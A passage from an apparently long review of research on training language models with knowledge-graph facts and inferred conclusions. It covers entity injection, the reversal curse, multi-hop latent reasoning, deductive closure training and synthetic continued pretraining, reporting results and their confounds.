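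Their remedy is a much smaller graph, WordNet, which has about 117,000 concepts, compared with more than 80 million entities in Wikidata. For each name they kept only its title, its type in Wikidata and the matching WordNet concept, so a sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat ends with "(Grumpy Cat cat animal)". On FewRel, BERT scored 87.34 with the right concepts, 84.89 with none and 83.43 with random ones. The drop with random concepts is good evidence that the network was using them.

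The results on the other tests were less clear. On Open Entity, the scores were 75.47 with the right concepts and 75.09 with random ones. On TACRED the gap was 5.5 points, but the runs with random concepts varied too much for this to be strong evidence. FewRel is also the test on which ERNIE lost 2.5 points without its entity vectors, and Fu and colleagues' main comparison of relevant and random facts in ERNIE does not include it. The pruned graph's success may therefore be partly due to the choice of test.

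The study is also limited to fine-tuning, mostly of BERT and RoBERTa. Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned ERNIE, but it had already been pre-trained with the correct entities, and they acknowledge that injecting knowledge during pre-training has had some success.

### How much a network retains

Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, examined how knowledge training had changed ERNIE and K-Adapter, which adds small trainable layers to a frozen RoBERTa. They took each entity's vector before and after the training and fitted a small graph network to reproduce the change by mixing in the vectors of the entity's neighbours in the knowledge graph. If Kirkcaldy's vector makes up a large share of the mixture for Adam Smith, the language model has presumably absorbed the fact that Smith was born there. They counted a fact as absorbed when the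 neighbour's share was above 0.1.

By this measure, the two models absorbed roughly 20–30% of the triples, though a breakdown for K-Adapter gives 10%. K-Adapter absorbed less than 0.01% of dates of birth and death. The share absorbed had almost no correlation (−0.0055) with the number of training sentences aligned with a fact, so more repetition didn't help.

These percentages are rough. Hou and colleagues chose the threshold by rule of thumb, and their method ignores which relation connects two entities. The shares for each entity also add up to one, so at most nine of its facts can exceed 0.1. A country with thousands of triples will therefore look poorly learned no matter how much the network learned about it. Facts already encoded in RoBERTa may not register either, because the method measures change.

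A retraining experiment gives firmer evidence. The researchers retrained K-Adapter on only the tenth of its training data that matched triples it had absorbed. Its F1 score went from 75.94 to 75.95 on Open Entity and from 76.69 to 76.59 on FIGER, a similar test, so the other nine-tenths of the data had been unnecessary for these two tests.

### Rewriting facts as sentences

Once facts are written as text, a network can train on them without an entity linker or special layers. The text can be a crude string or a fluent sentence. For the KELM corpus of 2021, Oshin Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, to write sentences from Wikidata triples. The corpus has 15.6 million sentences, such as "Quentin Tarantino won the Palme d'Or in 1994 for Pulp Fiction". Generating sentences this way takes more work than filling in a template, and some triples never become a valid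 sentence.

Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *SKILL*, investigated whether the fluent sentences are worth the trouble. They continued the pre-training of T5 on a half-and-half mix of web text and facts. The facts were either KELM sentences or bare triples from the same version of Wikidata, and the model had to fill in a hidden subject or object, as in "Pulp Fiction, award received, …". A control model trained on the same amount of web text with no facts. The team then fine-tuned every model to answer questions from memory. The largest, with 11 billion parameters, gave these percentages of exactly correct answers:

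| Question set | Original T5 | Web text only | Web text and triples | Web text and KELM sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 45.02 | 44.14 | 47.25 | 45.90 |
| WikiHop | 24.80 | 22.23 | 27.65 | 26.26 |
| TriviaQA | 42.21 | 40.99 | 43.54 | 42.95 |
| Natural Questions | 32.27 | 31.08 | 32.74 | 32.60 |

Bare triples did at least as well as fluent sentences here, and in the smaller models the two were within about a point of each other. This is useful because a program can feed in triples from any graph without first turning them into sentences.

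The evidence that the facts themselves helped is weaker. Further training on web text alone made the largest model worse, possibly because it had seen the same text before, so the original T5 is the fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, the model trained with triples scored 2.2 points higher on FreebaseQA and 2.9 points higher on WikiHop. But FreebaseQA was built from triples in Freebase, most of which Wikidata later imported, and WikiHop was built from triples in Wikidata itself. The gains were smaller on TriviaQA (1.3 points) and Natural Questions (0.5), which have no such connection. On both of these, the 800-million-parameter model did slightly better when trained on web text alone than on web text with triples. It also had half as many training steps, because the web-text control matched only the web-text half of the mix.

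Training on a smaller graph had a much larger effect. Moiseev and colleagues trained the 800-million-parameter model on 134,741 triples about films, going through them about 380 times. Its accuracy rose from 24.5% to 71.5% on questions that need a single triple, but only from 32.7% to 33.6% on questions that need two.

### Triples compared with text that people wrote

KELM sentences are made from triples, so *SKILL* does not compare triples with text that people wrote. ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts, allows that comparison because its makers derived it from Open Mind Common Sense, a collection of English sentences. In *Neuro-symbolic Architectures for Context Understanding*, strings made from ConceptNet triples brought little gain. Pre-training instead on about 930,000 of the original sentences raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 64.1%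 to 65.2%. Pre-training on ATOMIC, a graph of if-then facts about people's actions and motives, lowered it to 61.2%.

ConceptNet's triples were more useful as input. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA reached 67.3% when a program looked up the triples that linked each question to its possible answers and supplied them with the question. The test favours this method, however, because people wrote its questions from pieces of ConceptNet, so the lookup can retrieve the triples a question was based on.

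*Infusing Knowledge into Large Language Models with Contextual Prompts* also reports better results when text is added to triples than with triples alone. In its main experiment, small versions of Flan-T5, a T5 model tuned to follow instructions, were trained to supply the missing object of a triple. The smallest was right 52.8% of the time after training on triples alone, and 80.0% of the time when the training prompts also included sentences about the entities, even though the test prompts did not. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because a sentence about an entity often covers several facts, so some of the training sentences may have stated facts from the test set.

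The same training lowered scores on TriviaQA. The original model scored 27.1%, the one trained with sentences 20.0%, and the one trained on triples alone 16.7%. Training a small model on a narrow task can evidently harm it more than the facts help.

### Ontology-guided writing and relation questions

More recent work has tried to avoid this kind of damage. Liu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *OntoTune*, had a model write its own training text with the help of an ontology. They used Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, and SNOMED CT, a medical ontology with about 368,000 concepts. OntoTune works in four steps:

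1. The model writes a text about a medical concept, such as a definition with a comparison to related terms.
2. It writes the text again with the concept's definition, broader classes and synonyms in the prompt.
3. A program measures how similar the two texts are and keeps the least similar pairs, on the assumption that the model has not yet mastered those concepts.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the ontology-guided text when the ontology entry is absent from the prompt.

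If f is the model, θ its weights before training and θ′ its weights afterwards, x the request and o the ontology entry, the aim is

$$f_{\theta'}(x) = f_{\theta}(x, o)$$

Average accuracy on six sets of medical questions rose from 56.9% to 58.7%. Training the same model directly on the ontology's relations, by having it list each concept's broader classes and synonyms, lowered its accuracy to 49.9%. Most of that loss was probably in how the model answered rather than in what it knew, because after further fine-tuning on medical questions it reached 60.7%, slightly above the 60.2% of plain Llama 3 with the same fine-tuning. OntoTune reached 62.5%. Three medical models that other groups had built by training Llama 3 on large collections of text scored between 58.7% and 61.7%. An ontology therefore did at least as well as a large amount of raw data here, though the training recipes also differed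 in other ways.

OntoTune's gain can't be explained by training on a stronger model's texts, because the model wrote its own. Training on texts from two stronger models instead gave lower averages, 60.9% and 61.2%. The ontology's contribution is less clear. SNOMED CT had definitions for only 8,275 of its concepts, and Llama 3 wrote the missing ones. The main experiments also don't include a model trained on texts it wrote without the ontology, or with the entries of unrelated concepts.

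Other researchers turn graphs into questions. Kim and colleagues (2022) made synthetic question sets from commonsense graphs and studied how well models trained on them handled new tests. *What Survives a Loop?* (Peng and Decker, November 2026), a study mainly about network design, compared such questions with plain descriptions. Before fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA, a model was trained on definitions and example sentences for relevant concepts, on questions made from triples, or on both in that order. For example, a program turns (bird, CapableOf, fly) into a question like "What can a bird do?" with five options. It takes the four wrong options from other triples with the same relation, leaving out anything the graph lists as true of birds. Because the graph is incomplete, some "wrong" options may still be right.

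Peng and Decker tested fourteen models, each with fewer than 140 million parameters. They had trained eight from scratch, and other groups had released the remaining six. The accuracies below, in percent, are for five of those six.

| Model | Fine-tuning only | Descriptions first | Relation questions first | Descriptions, then questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50.12 | 50.68 | 52.78 | 53.18 |
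| RoBERTa | 60.68 | 60.84 | 63.26 | 63.58 |
| GPT-2 | 31.83 | 43.35 | 49.80 | 50.52 |
| GPT-Neo | 43.51 | 43.35 | 43.76 | 45.12 |
| OPT | 49.32 | 49.40 | 52.38 | 51.89 |

Training on relation questions helped all fourteen models, ten of them by between 2 and 4.1 points. Training on descriptions alone helped ten and hurt four. Training on descriptions before the relation questions was better than the questions alone for eight models, worse for five and no different for one. The test has 1,241 questions, so the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.4 points, and each model had only one training run. Most of the individual differences are therefore too small to rely on, but chance is unlikely to explain why all fourteen models improved with relation questions.

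These gains may not have come from the facts, though. The relation questions have the same five-option format as CommonsenseQA and train the same scoring layer, and they gave the models extra training that the directly fine-tuned models did not have. GPT-2 gained 18 points, but it started from an unusually low score and had already gained 11.5 from descriptions alone, so it seems that almost any extra training would have helped it. The study has no random-knowledge baseline, such as practice on relation questions about concepts unrelated to CommonsenseQA.

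## Whether trained models draw the inferences themselves

Adding inferred facts to training text would be pointless if a network already inferred them from the asserted ones. To test this, researchers train a model on some premises and then ask for a conclusion that was not in its training data. This is difficult with ordinary text, which may state both the premise and the conclusion, so a model could have memorized both. For example, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, searched Google for "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia" and "Indonesia's capital is Jakarta" and got 54,800 hits for one and 1,290 for the other. They therefore trained BERT from scratch on triples about made-up entities.

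### Which rules BERT learned

Kassner and colleagues built a separate training set for each of six rules. In each set, half of the relations followed the rule and the other half linked entities at random. They trained BERT on all the premises and 90% of the conclusions, then tested whether it could predict the last word of each remaining conclusion.

| Rule | Example | Precision on unseen conclusions (%) |
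|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack is married to Michelle, so Michelle is married to Barack | 98.4 |
| Equivalence | Birds can fly, so birds are able to fly | 98.3 |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.2 |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so it has hair | 80.5 |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.5 |
| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, so leopards are faster than snails | 0.01 |

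BERT failed completely at composition, the only rule that needs two premises. Chaining "subclass of" links is also composition. The step from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is a mammal" could be easier if the training text describes hundreds of other dogs as mammals, because it then works like an implication.

The scores for symmetry and inversion are less impressive than they look. BERT also reversed nearly all of the random relations, so it had learned that the order of the names never matters. When the researchers added clearly one-way relations, it still treated 85% of the unseen cases as symmetric. The negation score rose to 91% with 125 attributes instead of 1,000, which suggests that BERT was learning pairs of opposites rather than the meaning of "not".

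BERT's score on composition reached 76% after Kassner and colleagues arranged the entities in groups of ten interchangeable members. But if every member of one group is faster than every member of another, there are 100 conclusions, and about 90 of them were in the training set. BERT could have filled in the rest by analogy, without combining premises.

### The reversal curse

Models that predict text from left to right have trouble even with inferences from a single premise. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always appeared with the name first, thirty always with the description first, and another thirty in both orders to show the model that such facts can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 wordings.

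When the question followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 produced the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. When the question reversed that order, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%, and the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. More data, other model sizes and a different model family made no difference.

The problem was milder with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data.

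The likely cause is the training objective. For a sentence that gives A and then B, next-word training increases

$$\log p(A) + \log p(B \mid A)$$

To answer the reverse question, the model needs a high $p(A \mid B)$, which is not in the sum. Berglund and colleagues suggest that each training step changes the representation of A so that it helps to predict B, but does not change the representation of B so that it helps to predict A.

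BERT's high score for symmetry fits this explanation. It is trained to predict hidden words at any position, so one triple can teach it to predict either name from the other. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) likewise found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-word training but used every text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed and names left intact. Models trained this way did much better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computing. They argue that training on the whole internet would not solve the reversal curse, because most facts are mentioned rarely, so many appear in only one order.

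### Storing a fact and using it

A model can even fail to answer a question that asks for a fact in the same direction as its training text stated it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birth city, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

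Models trained on one biography per person memorized the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Training on five biographies per person, with different wordings and shuffled sentences, raised the score to 96.6%. Different wordings alone raised it to 41%, and five shuffled copies of the same sentences raised it to 70%.

To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers on the network's internal vectors at different points in a biography. When the network had been trained on single biographies, the classifiers could rarely predict the employer until the word just before it. The network had tied the employer to the whole preceding passage, including the birthday and university, so the name alone did not retrieve it. When the network had been trained on varied biographies, the classifiers could predict all six attributes as soon as the name had appeared.

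Inferred statements mention the same entities in new sentences, so training on them may help a network retrieve facts it has already stored. A comparison network trained only on the asserted facts therefore needs to see those facts in varied wording.

In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) asked models that could retrieve these facts almost perfectly to draw simple conclusions from them. One task was to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. Although there are only twelve months to classify, the models were right 75.9% of the time after 10,000 training examples, when guessing would give 50%. They reached 94.2% when they wrote down the month first. Another task was to compare two people's university subjects on an arbitrary ranking of 100 subjects. After training on 50,000 people, the models were right 53.9% of the time when they answered immediately and 99.6% when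 they wrote down both subjects first. Practice with written steps did not improve their immediate answers.

### Joining two stored facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested composition in much more capable models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the models on pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and put the two facts in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a two-step question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer. They tested the models on another 243 pairs.

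The models recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. They did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document. Their accuracy was also higher, about 20%, when one fact was invented and the other was real and learned in pre-training, for example when the model learned someone's favourite programming language and had to name that language's creator.

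Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from the middle entity's two roles. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find Hay's birthplace, it must use "Hay" as the input to a second lookup, and the same representation may not work for both.

Later work supports this account. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network from scratch on artificial facts and some two-step questions. It learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had been the second step of some training question, but always failed if it had seen that fact only on its own. The lower layers identified the middle entity, but for a fact learned on its own they also found the answer, so the upper layers had only learned to pass it on. Running the same layers twice fixed the problem, because the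 second lookup could then use what the first had learned. This may also explain the 20% in the mixed test, since pre-training data probably contains real facts in many combinations.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found the same fault in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. After fine-tuning on a new fact, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan, the models could repeat it at least 97% of the time. But they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that needed the fact as a first step, such as who that person's head of state is, compared with 51–54% when the fact came from pre-training. Additional practice questions written by another language model did not help.

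Shi then added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h(d) - e(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e(o) \rVert^2}$$

Here h(d) is the model's internal vector after it reads a description such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, and e(o) is the original model's vector after it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Making the two vectors similar raised accuracy to 62–71%, although the models had never been trained on two-step questions. The models could already take the second step, but ordinary fine-tuning had stored the new fact in a form that this step could not use.

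### Facts in the prompt

GPT-4 easily reversed a fact when the fact was in its prompt, so the results above don't show that models cannot follow the logic. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared how well recent open models, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, combine facts from the prompt and from memory with written reasoning turned off. Its questions linked facts from Wikidata, as in "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The memory test included only questions for which the model knew every individual fact. The prompt test replaced the names with invented ones and mixed in 16 irrelevant chains of facts.

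The models joined two facts from the prompt 100% of the time, but two facts from memory only 37–64% of the time. With four facts from memory, accuracy was 12% or less. Accuracy also fell for longer chains in the prompt, to between 4% and 29% with six facts.

Small models may struggle to combine even two facts in the prompt. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with up to eight billion parameters on a trillion or more tokens of web text. He gave them three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three years, and they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

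Models draw inferences more readily from facts in a prompt than from facts they learned in training. A possible remedy is to let a model draw conclusions from facts in its prompt and then train it on those conclusions, as Lampinen and colleagues have done.

### Larger models and written-out reasoning

Scale has reduced the failure but not removed it. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested commercial models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately. The newer ones did better when the prompt also contained a meaningless count from 1 to 300, and their scores below come from prompts with that count.

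| Model | Two steps (%) | Three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

No model did much better than chance with four steps. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt suppressed it indirectly. There is a small chance hidden reasoning inflated its score. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

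Tests on real facts can overstate this ability. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "United States" just because her name and the country often occur together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, where they excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Greenblatt avoided the problem by combining facts that have little to do with each other.

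Writing out the reasoning helps more than scale does, and current models usually do this before answering. Once a model has written "Hay", the name is part of its input, and the second lookup is an ordinary question about Hay. So if a model can recall each fact in a chain, there is much less reason to store every conclusion, provided the model has time to write and takes the right steps.

Reversal is harder to fix by writing out steps, because there may be no first step to write. Allen-Zhu and Li found one exception, in which GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. It could do this because Bible texts online have numbers both before and after the verses. *Pride and Prejudice* has no such numbers, and GPT-4 correctly gave the sentence before a given one only 0.8% of the time, compared with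 65.9% for the sentence after.

### Whether the conclusions are redundant

The most direct test of whether a model draws inferences when it answers immediately is to add the conclusions to its training data and see what changes. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, using 100,000 invented biographies in which they gave each person a friend and an enemy. A small GPT-2 model answered 97% of questions about single facts but almost none that required combining facts, such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?"

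They then added two-step conclusions about some of the people to the pre-training text. After fine-tuning on two-step questions about three-quarters of these people, the model correctly answered 54% of such questions about the remaining quarter if the conclusions were written as sentences, and 71% if written as triples. The conclusions were clearly not redundant, but accuracy stayed at 1–2% for people whose conclusions had been left out, and the model failed three-step questions about everyone. It had apparently learned the added conclusions but not how to draw new ones.

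The conclusions helped only if they left out the friend's name. When the text named the friend, accuracy was 2%, probably because the model could predict the birthday from the friend's name without connecting it with Zinedine. The added text could also displace other knowledge. Conclusions made up 70% of the training mix, and in the version with triples, accuracy on single facts about the people left out fell to 40%. A Llama-style network of similar size kept 99% accuracy with the same mix.

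## Adding inferred statements to the training text

Karmim and colleagues could generate their conclusions with a simple program because they had invented the people and all the facts about them. Real data rarely includes the conclusions that follow from it, so some researchers derive them with a rule engine, and others ask a language model to infer them from a text.

### Inferences from a rule engine

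Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Large Enterprise Language Models via Ontological Reasoning*, used a reasoner called Vadalog, which applies a company's business rules to its database until nothing new follows. Their example is a market with three rules:

1. If a trader asks to buy at a time when the market is not closed, the market accepts the order.
2. If the market accepts the order, the trader holds a position worth the amount bought times the price.
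3. If the trader sells later, the profit or loss is the amount times the new price, minus the position's original value.

In the database, a trader called EGTech asks for 0.3 units at time 1, when the price is 124, and sells at time 9, when the price is 147. The market's only recorded closure is at time 5. The market accepts the order under rule 1. Rule 2 gives a position worth 0.3 × 124 = 37.2, and rule 3 gives a profit of 0.3 × 147 − 37.2 = 6.9.

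A program then writes out each step as a sentence that starts with the premises and ends with the conclusion. The researchers give a large language model such as GPT-3 only the rules, with placeholders for names and numbers. The model writes question-and-answer pairs containing these placeholders, which the program fills in from the derived facts. This keeps the company's data private and gives the large model little chance to add facts of its own, a common confound when a strong model writes the training data.

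Baldazzi and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of T5-large for ten passes each, one on the database facts and the other on the inferences. They illustrated the results with answers to six questions but did not attempt a full evaluation. The models' answers differed most on questions about reasons. When asked why the market accepted EGTech's order, the facts-only model answered "As it is a trade", while the model trained on inferences answered that the market was not closed.

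The comparison has several weaknesses. The facts-only model gave the figures 37.2 and 6.9, which in the printed example come only from applying the rules. T5 is unlikely to have done the arithmetic, so the facts-only training data probably included some derived facts. The other model's training pairs included almost the same question about why the market accepted the order, so it may have remembered the answer. It was also the only model trained on any text based on the rules. A third model, trained on the facts and a plain statement of the three rules, would have shown whether the worked inferences added anything.

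One of its answers also contradicted the example's data. When asked how EGTech could hold a position worth 3, it gave the price as 10. That price would make the position worth 3 (0.3 × 10), but the recorded price is 124.

### Deductive closure training

Most text doesn't come with formal rules. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, therefore used the language model as its own reasoner. A model may be unable to say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, yet answer correctly when the prompt contains his dates. It can therefore work out what follows from a fact in its prompt, write the conclusion down, and train on it. The method has four steps:

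1. Collect some seed statements, either from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. Prompt the model to write statements that each seed implies and others that contradict it. As an optional double-check, ask the model whether each implication or contradiction really holds, and discard the doubtful ones.
3. Label every statement true or false, choosing the most probable set of labels that is consistent.
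4. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

For the third step, let $t_j$ be the label of statement $r_j$, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Among all possible sets of labels T, the method picks

$$T^* = \arg\max_T \; c(T) \prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j)$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to each label. The factor c(T) is 0 if the seed is true while one of its implications is false or one of its contradictions is true. Otherwise it is 1.

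Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the seed "whales are fish", 0.1 to the implication "whales have gills" and 0.9 to the contradiction "whales are mammals". If the seed is true, whales must have gills and cannot be mammals, so the joint probability is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006. If the seed is false, the other two statements can take their more probable labels, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. The second result is higher, so the method rejects the seed, which the model would have accepted on its own. When the seed comes from a trusted source, its label stays true, and this step only removes statements that conflict with it.

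Akyürek and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 7B on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about entities. In the first experiment, the model generated all the seeds itself.

| What the model trained on | Accuracy on CREAK (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with a few examples in the prompt | 71.7 |
| Seeds that it considered probable | 80.0 |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions | 83.5 |
| The same, without the consistency step | 77.5 |
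| The same, with consistency step and double-check | 83.7 |

The best version gained 12 points and training on the seeds alone gained 8.3, a difference that is not statistically significant. Much of the improvement may have come from practice at judging claims.

In another experiment, the model saw the test claims without their labels and wrote related claims to train on. Its accuracy was 84.5%. Adding implications and contradictions lowered accuracy to 80.3%, while adding only those that passed the double-check raised it to 85.5%, so the double-checked inferences added one point at most.

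The evidence that inferences help is stronger when the facts are new. MQUAKE tests whether a model can work out the consequences of made-up changes to the world. For example, if a country gets a different prime minister, the model should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. When Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ten changes alone, it answered 0.7% of the questions correctly. Training on implications raised this to 20.0%, and it reached 41.7% when they prompted the model to recall related facts and combine them with the change. With 1,000 changes, the three figures were 4.1%, 8.1% and 12.3%. The results for ten changes are imprecise because each change has only three questions, but the three methods ranked in the same order with both numbers of changes.

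The recalled facts were already in the model's weights. The training text added the link between those facts and the change, which the model had failed to make when it trained on the change alone.

The method also reduced the reversal curse. After training on statements that gave a celebrity's parent, the model could name the child of a given parent 48.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. On two sets of invented names and descriptions, accuracy in the reverse direction rose only from 3.7% to 10.7% and from 3.0% to 15.7%. A short program can undo a reversal, so by the argument from epiplexity the reversed statement should add almost no information. It can still help a network that doesn't learn the reversed fact from the original sentence.

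### Conclusions about invented things

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used invented facts so that models could not answer from pre-training knowledge. Their richest dataset has 110 categories of animals and objects in a real-world hierarchy, with nonsense words replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Dogs are "gruds", mammals are "abmes" and warm-blooded is "rony". Part of the Rex example becomes "gruds are abmes, and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony".

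The researchers gave the facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from Google, in three ways:

- **Fine-tuning** on the training documents.
- **In-context learning**, with the training documents in the prompt. For the largest datasets they used one document in eight, because longer prompts caused interference.
- **Augmented fine-tuning**, on the documents together with conclusions that a language model had drawn from them in its prompt.

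Ordinary fine-tuning scored almost zero on reversed questions about the invented celebrities from the reversal-curse study, while in-context learning and augmented fine-tuning were close to perfect. A second test used 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Augmented fine-tuning did best there, and in-context learning had a smaller advantage over ordinary fine-tuning than in the first test, probably because nonsense words make long prompts harder to use.

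The syllogism test gave the model premises such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which imply that all troff are yomp. Ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because simple word associations sometimes lead to the right conclusion. In-context learning did much better, and augmented fine-tuning did better still.

In the hierarchy of gruds and abmes, ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance even on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts can act as clues. For example, if the training text says that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact may help the model place eagles among the birds. In-context learning usually did better than fine-tuning, and augmented fine-tuning often did best.

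The exception was a test on held-out categories. For each of these, the training text stated only the parent category, and the model had to work out everything else. Augmentation improved only slightly on ordinary fine-tuning here. A reasoner handles this case easily, since a single "subclass of" link lets it derive every inherited property. The result also suggests that clues from other facts contributed to the better scores on the other tests. But there may be a simpler reason for the small gain: the model that wrote the augmented text may have missed many of the conclusions, since in-context learning also did poorly on this test.

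Lampinen and colleagues compared two main ways of generating the extra text. In sentence-level augmentation, the model is given one sentence and generates rephrasings and reversals of it. In whole-dataset augmentation, the model is given all the training documents and prompted to list everything that follows from one document combined with the rest. Only whole-dataset augmentation can combine facts from different documents. It generally did better on the hierarchy, but the differences were not large, and both methods did better than no augmentation. Much of the benefit therefore seems to be available without combining documents.

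Augmented fine-tuning also worked better when each sentence was a separate training example. The researchers suspect that a model learns less from a statement when the preceding text already makes it easy to predict. This would also explain why adding conclusions stopped helping Karmim and colleagues' models when the conclusions included the friend's name.

The augmented text can contain the very conclusions that the test asks for, so a high score may partly reflect memory.

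### Rewriting a corpus around pairs of entities

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, worked with a much larger body of real text. They wanted Llama 3 8B to learn the contents of 265 articles and short books, totaling about 1.3 million tokens. In their method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 first lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document. It is then given the document again with two or three of those entities, and writes about how the entities are related in the document. This produced 455 million tokens of new text, 350 times the length of the original.

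EntiGraph uses its graph to choose what to write about. It doesn't store triples or apply formal rules. An article with 30 entities has 435 pairs, and the original author probably never discussed most of them together, so GPT-4 has to infer a connection.

The researchers tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each, without access to the articles. Training on the EntiGraph text raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, and each doubling of the number of tokens added roughly the same number of points. Training on the original articles instead made the model slightly worse. When the models could look up passages from the articles, the original model scored 60.4% and the EntiGraph model scored 62.6%.

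The most informative baseline was paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite the articles in easier and harder styles, then trained Llama 3 on the results. Accuracy rose more slowly as they added paraphrases than as they added EntiGraph text. But they stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases, a twelfth of the full EntiGraph corpus, so they did not compare the two methods at full size.

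To explain the gains, they described a model's knowledge as a square matrix M with a row and a column for each entity. The entry M(x, y) is 1 if the model knows the relation from x to y, and 0 if it doesn't. Training on the original text fills in only the relations that the text states. EntiGraph then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick two entities x and y at random.
2. Look for a path from x to y through relations in the original text.
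3. If there is one, add a relation from x to every entity along the path, including y.

For the ten-class chain, the matrix starts with nine of the 90 possible ordered pairs, or 10%. If the first random pair is the bottom class and the top one, the path runs through all ten classes and adds eight new links. A pair in the wrong order adds nothing. After enough rounds, the matrix contains all 45 valid links, or 50%. This is the deductive closure, so the matrix can't grow further.

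For large random graphs, Yang and colleagues derived the share of known pairs after t rounds:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(M_t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)(1 - a_k)^t\right)$$

Here p is the share known at the start, and C depends on how many pairs have a path between them. Pairs fall into groups that fill in at different speeds, and group k has size μ(k) and speed $a_k$. The curve rises quickly, then more slowly, then levels off. It closely fits the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens.

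That fit is limited evidence for the matrix model, because a curve with several adjustable parameters can match many kinds of slowing growth, and the experiment ended before the growth leveled off. The model also treats any two links as if they could be combined, which is right for "subclass of" but wrong for "parent of". It assumes that a network learns a relation fully from a single mention, which the biography experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li contradict. Some of EntiGraph's gain could therefore come from stating the original facts in many more ways.

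### What causes the gains

Repetition is the easiest explanation to rule out. Yang and colleagues tuned the number of passes over the original articles, and the model still got worse. In Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents based on existing ones, then pre-trained on both. This worked better than repeating the original documents with the same amount of computation. The new documents were not inferences, though, so this result shows only that adding new text can help more than repeating existing text.

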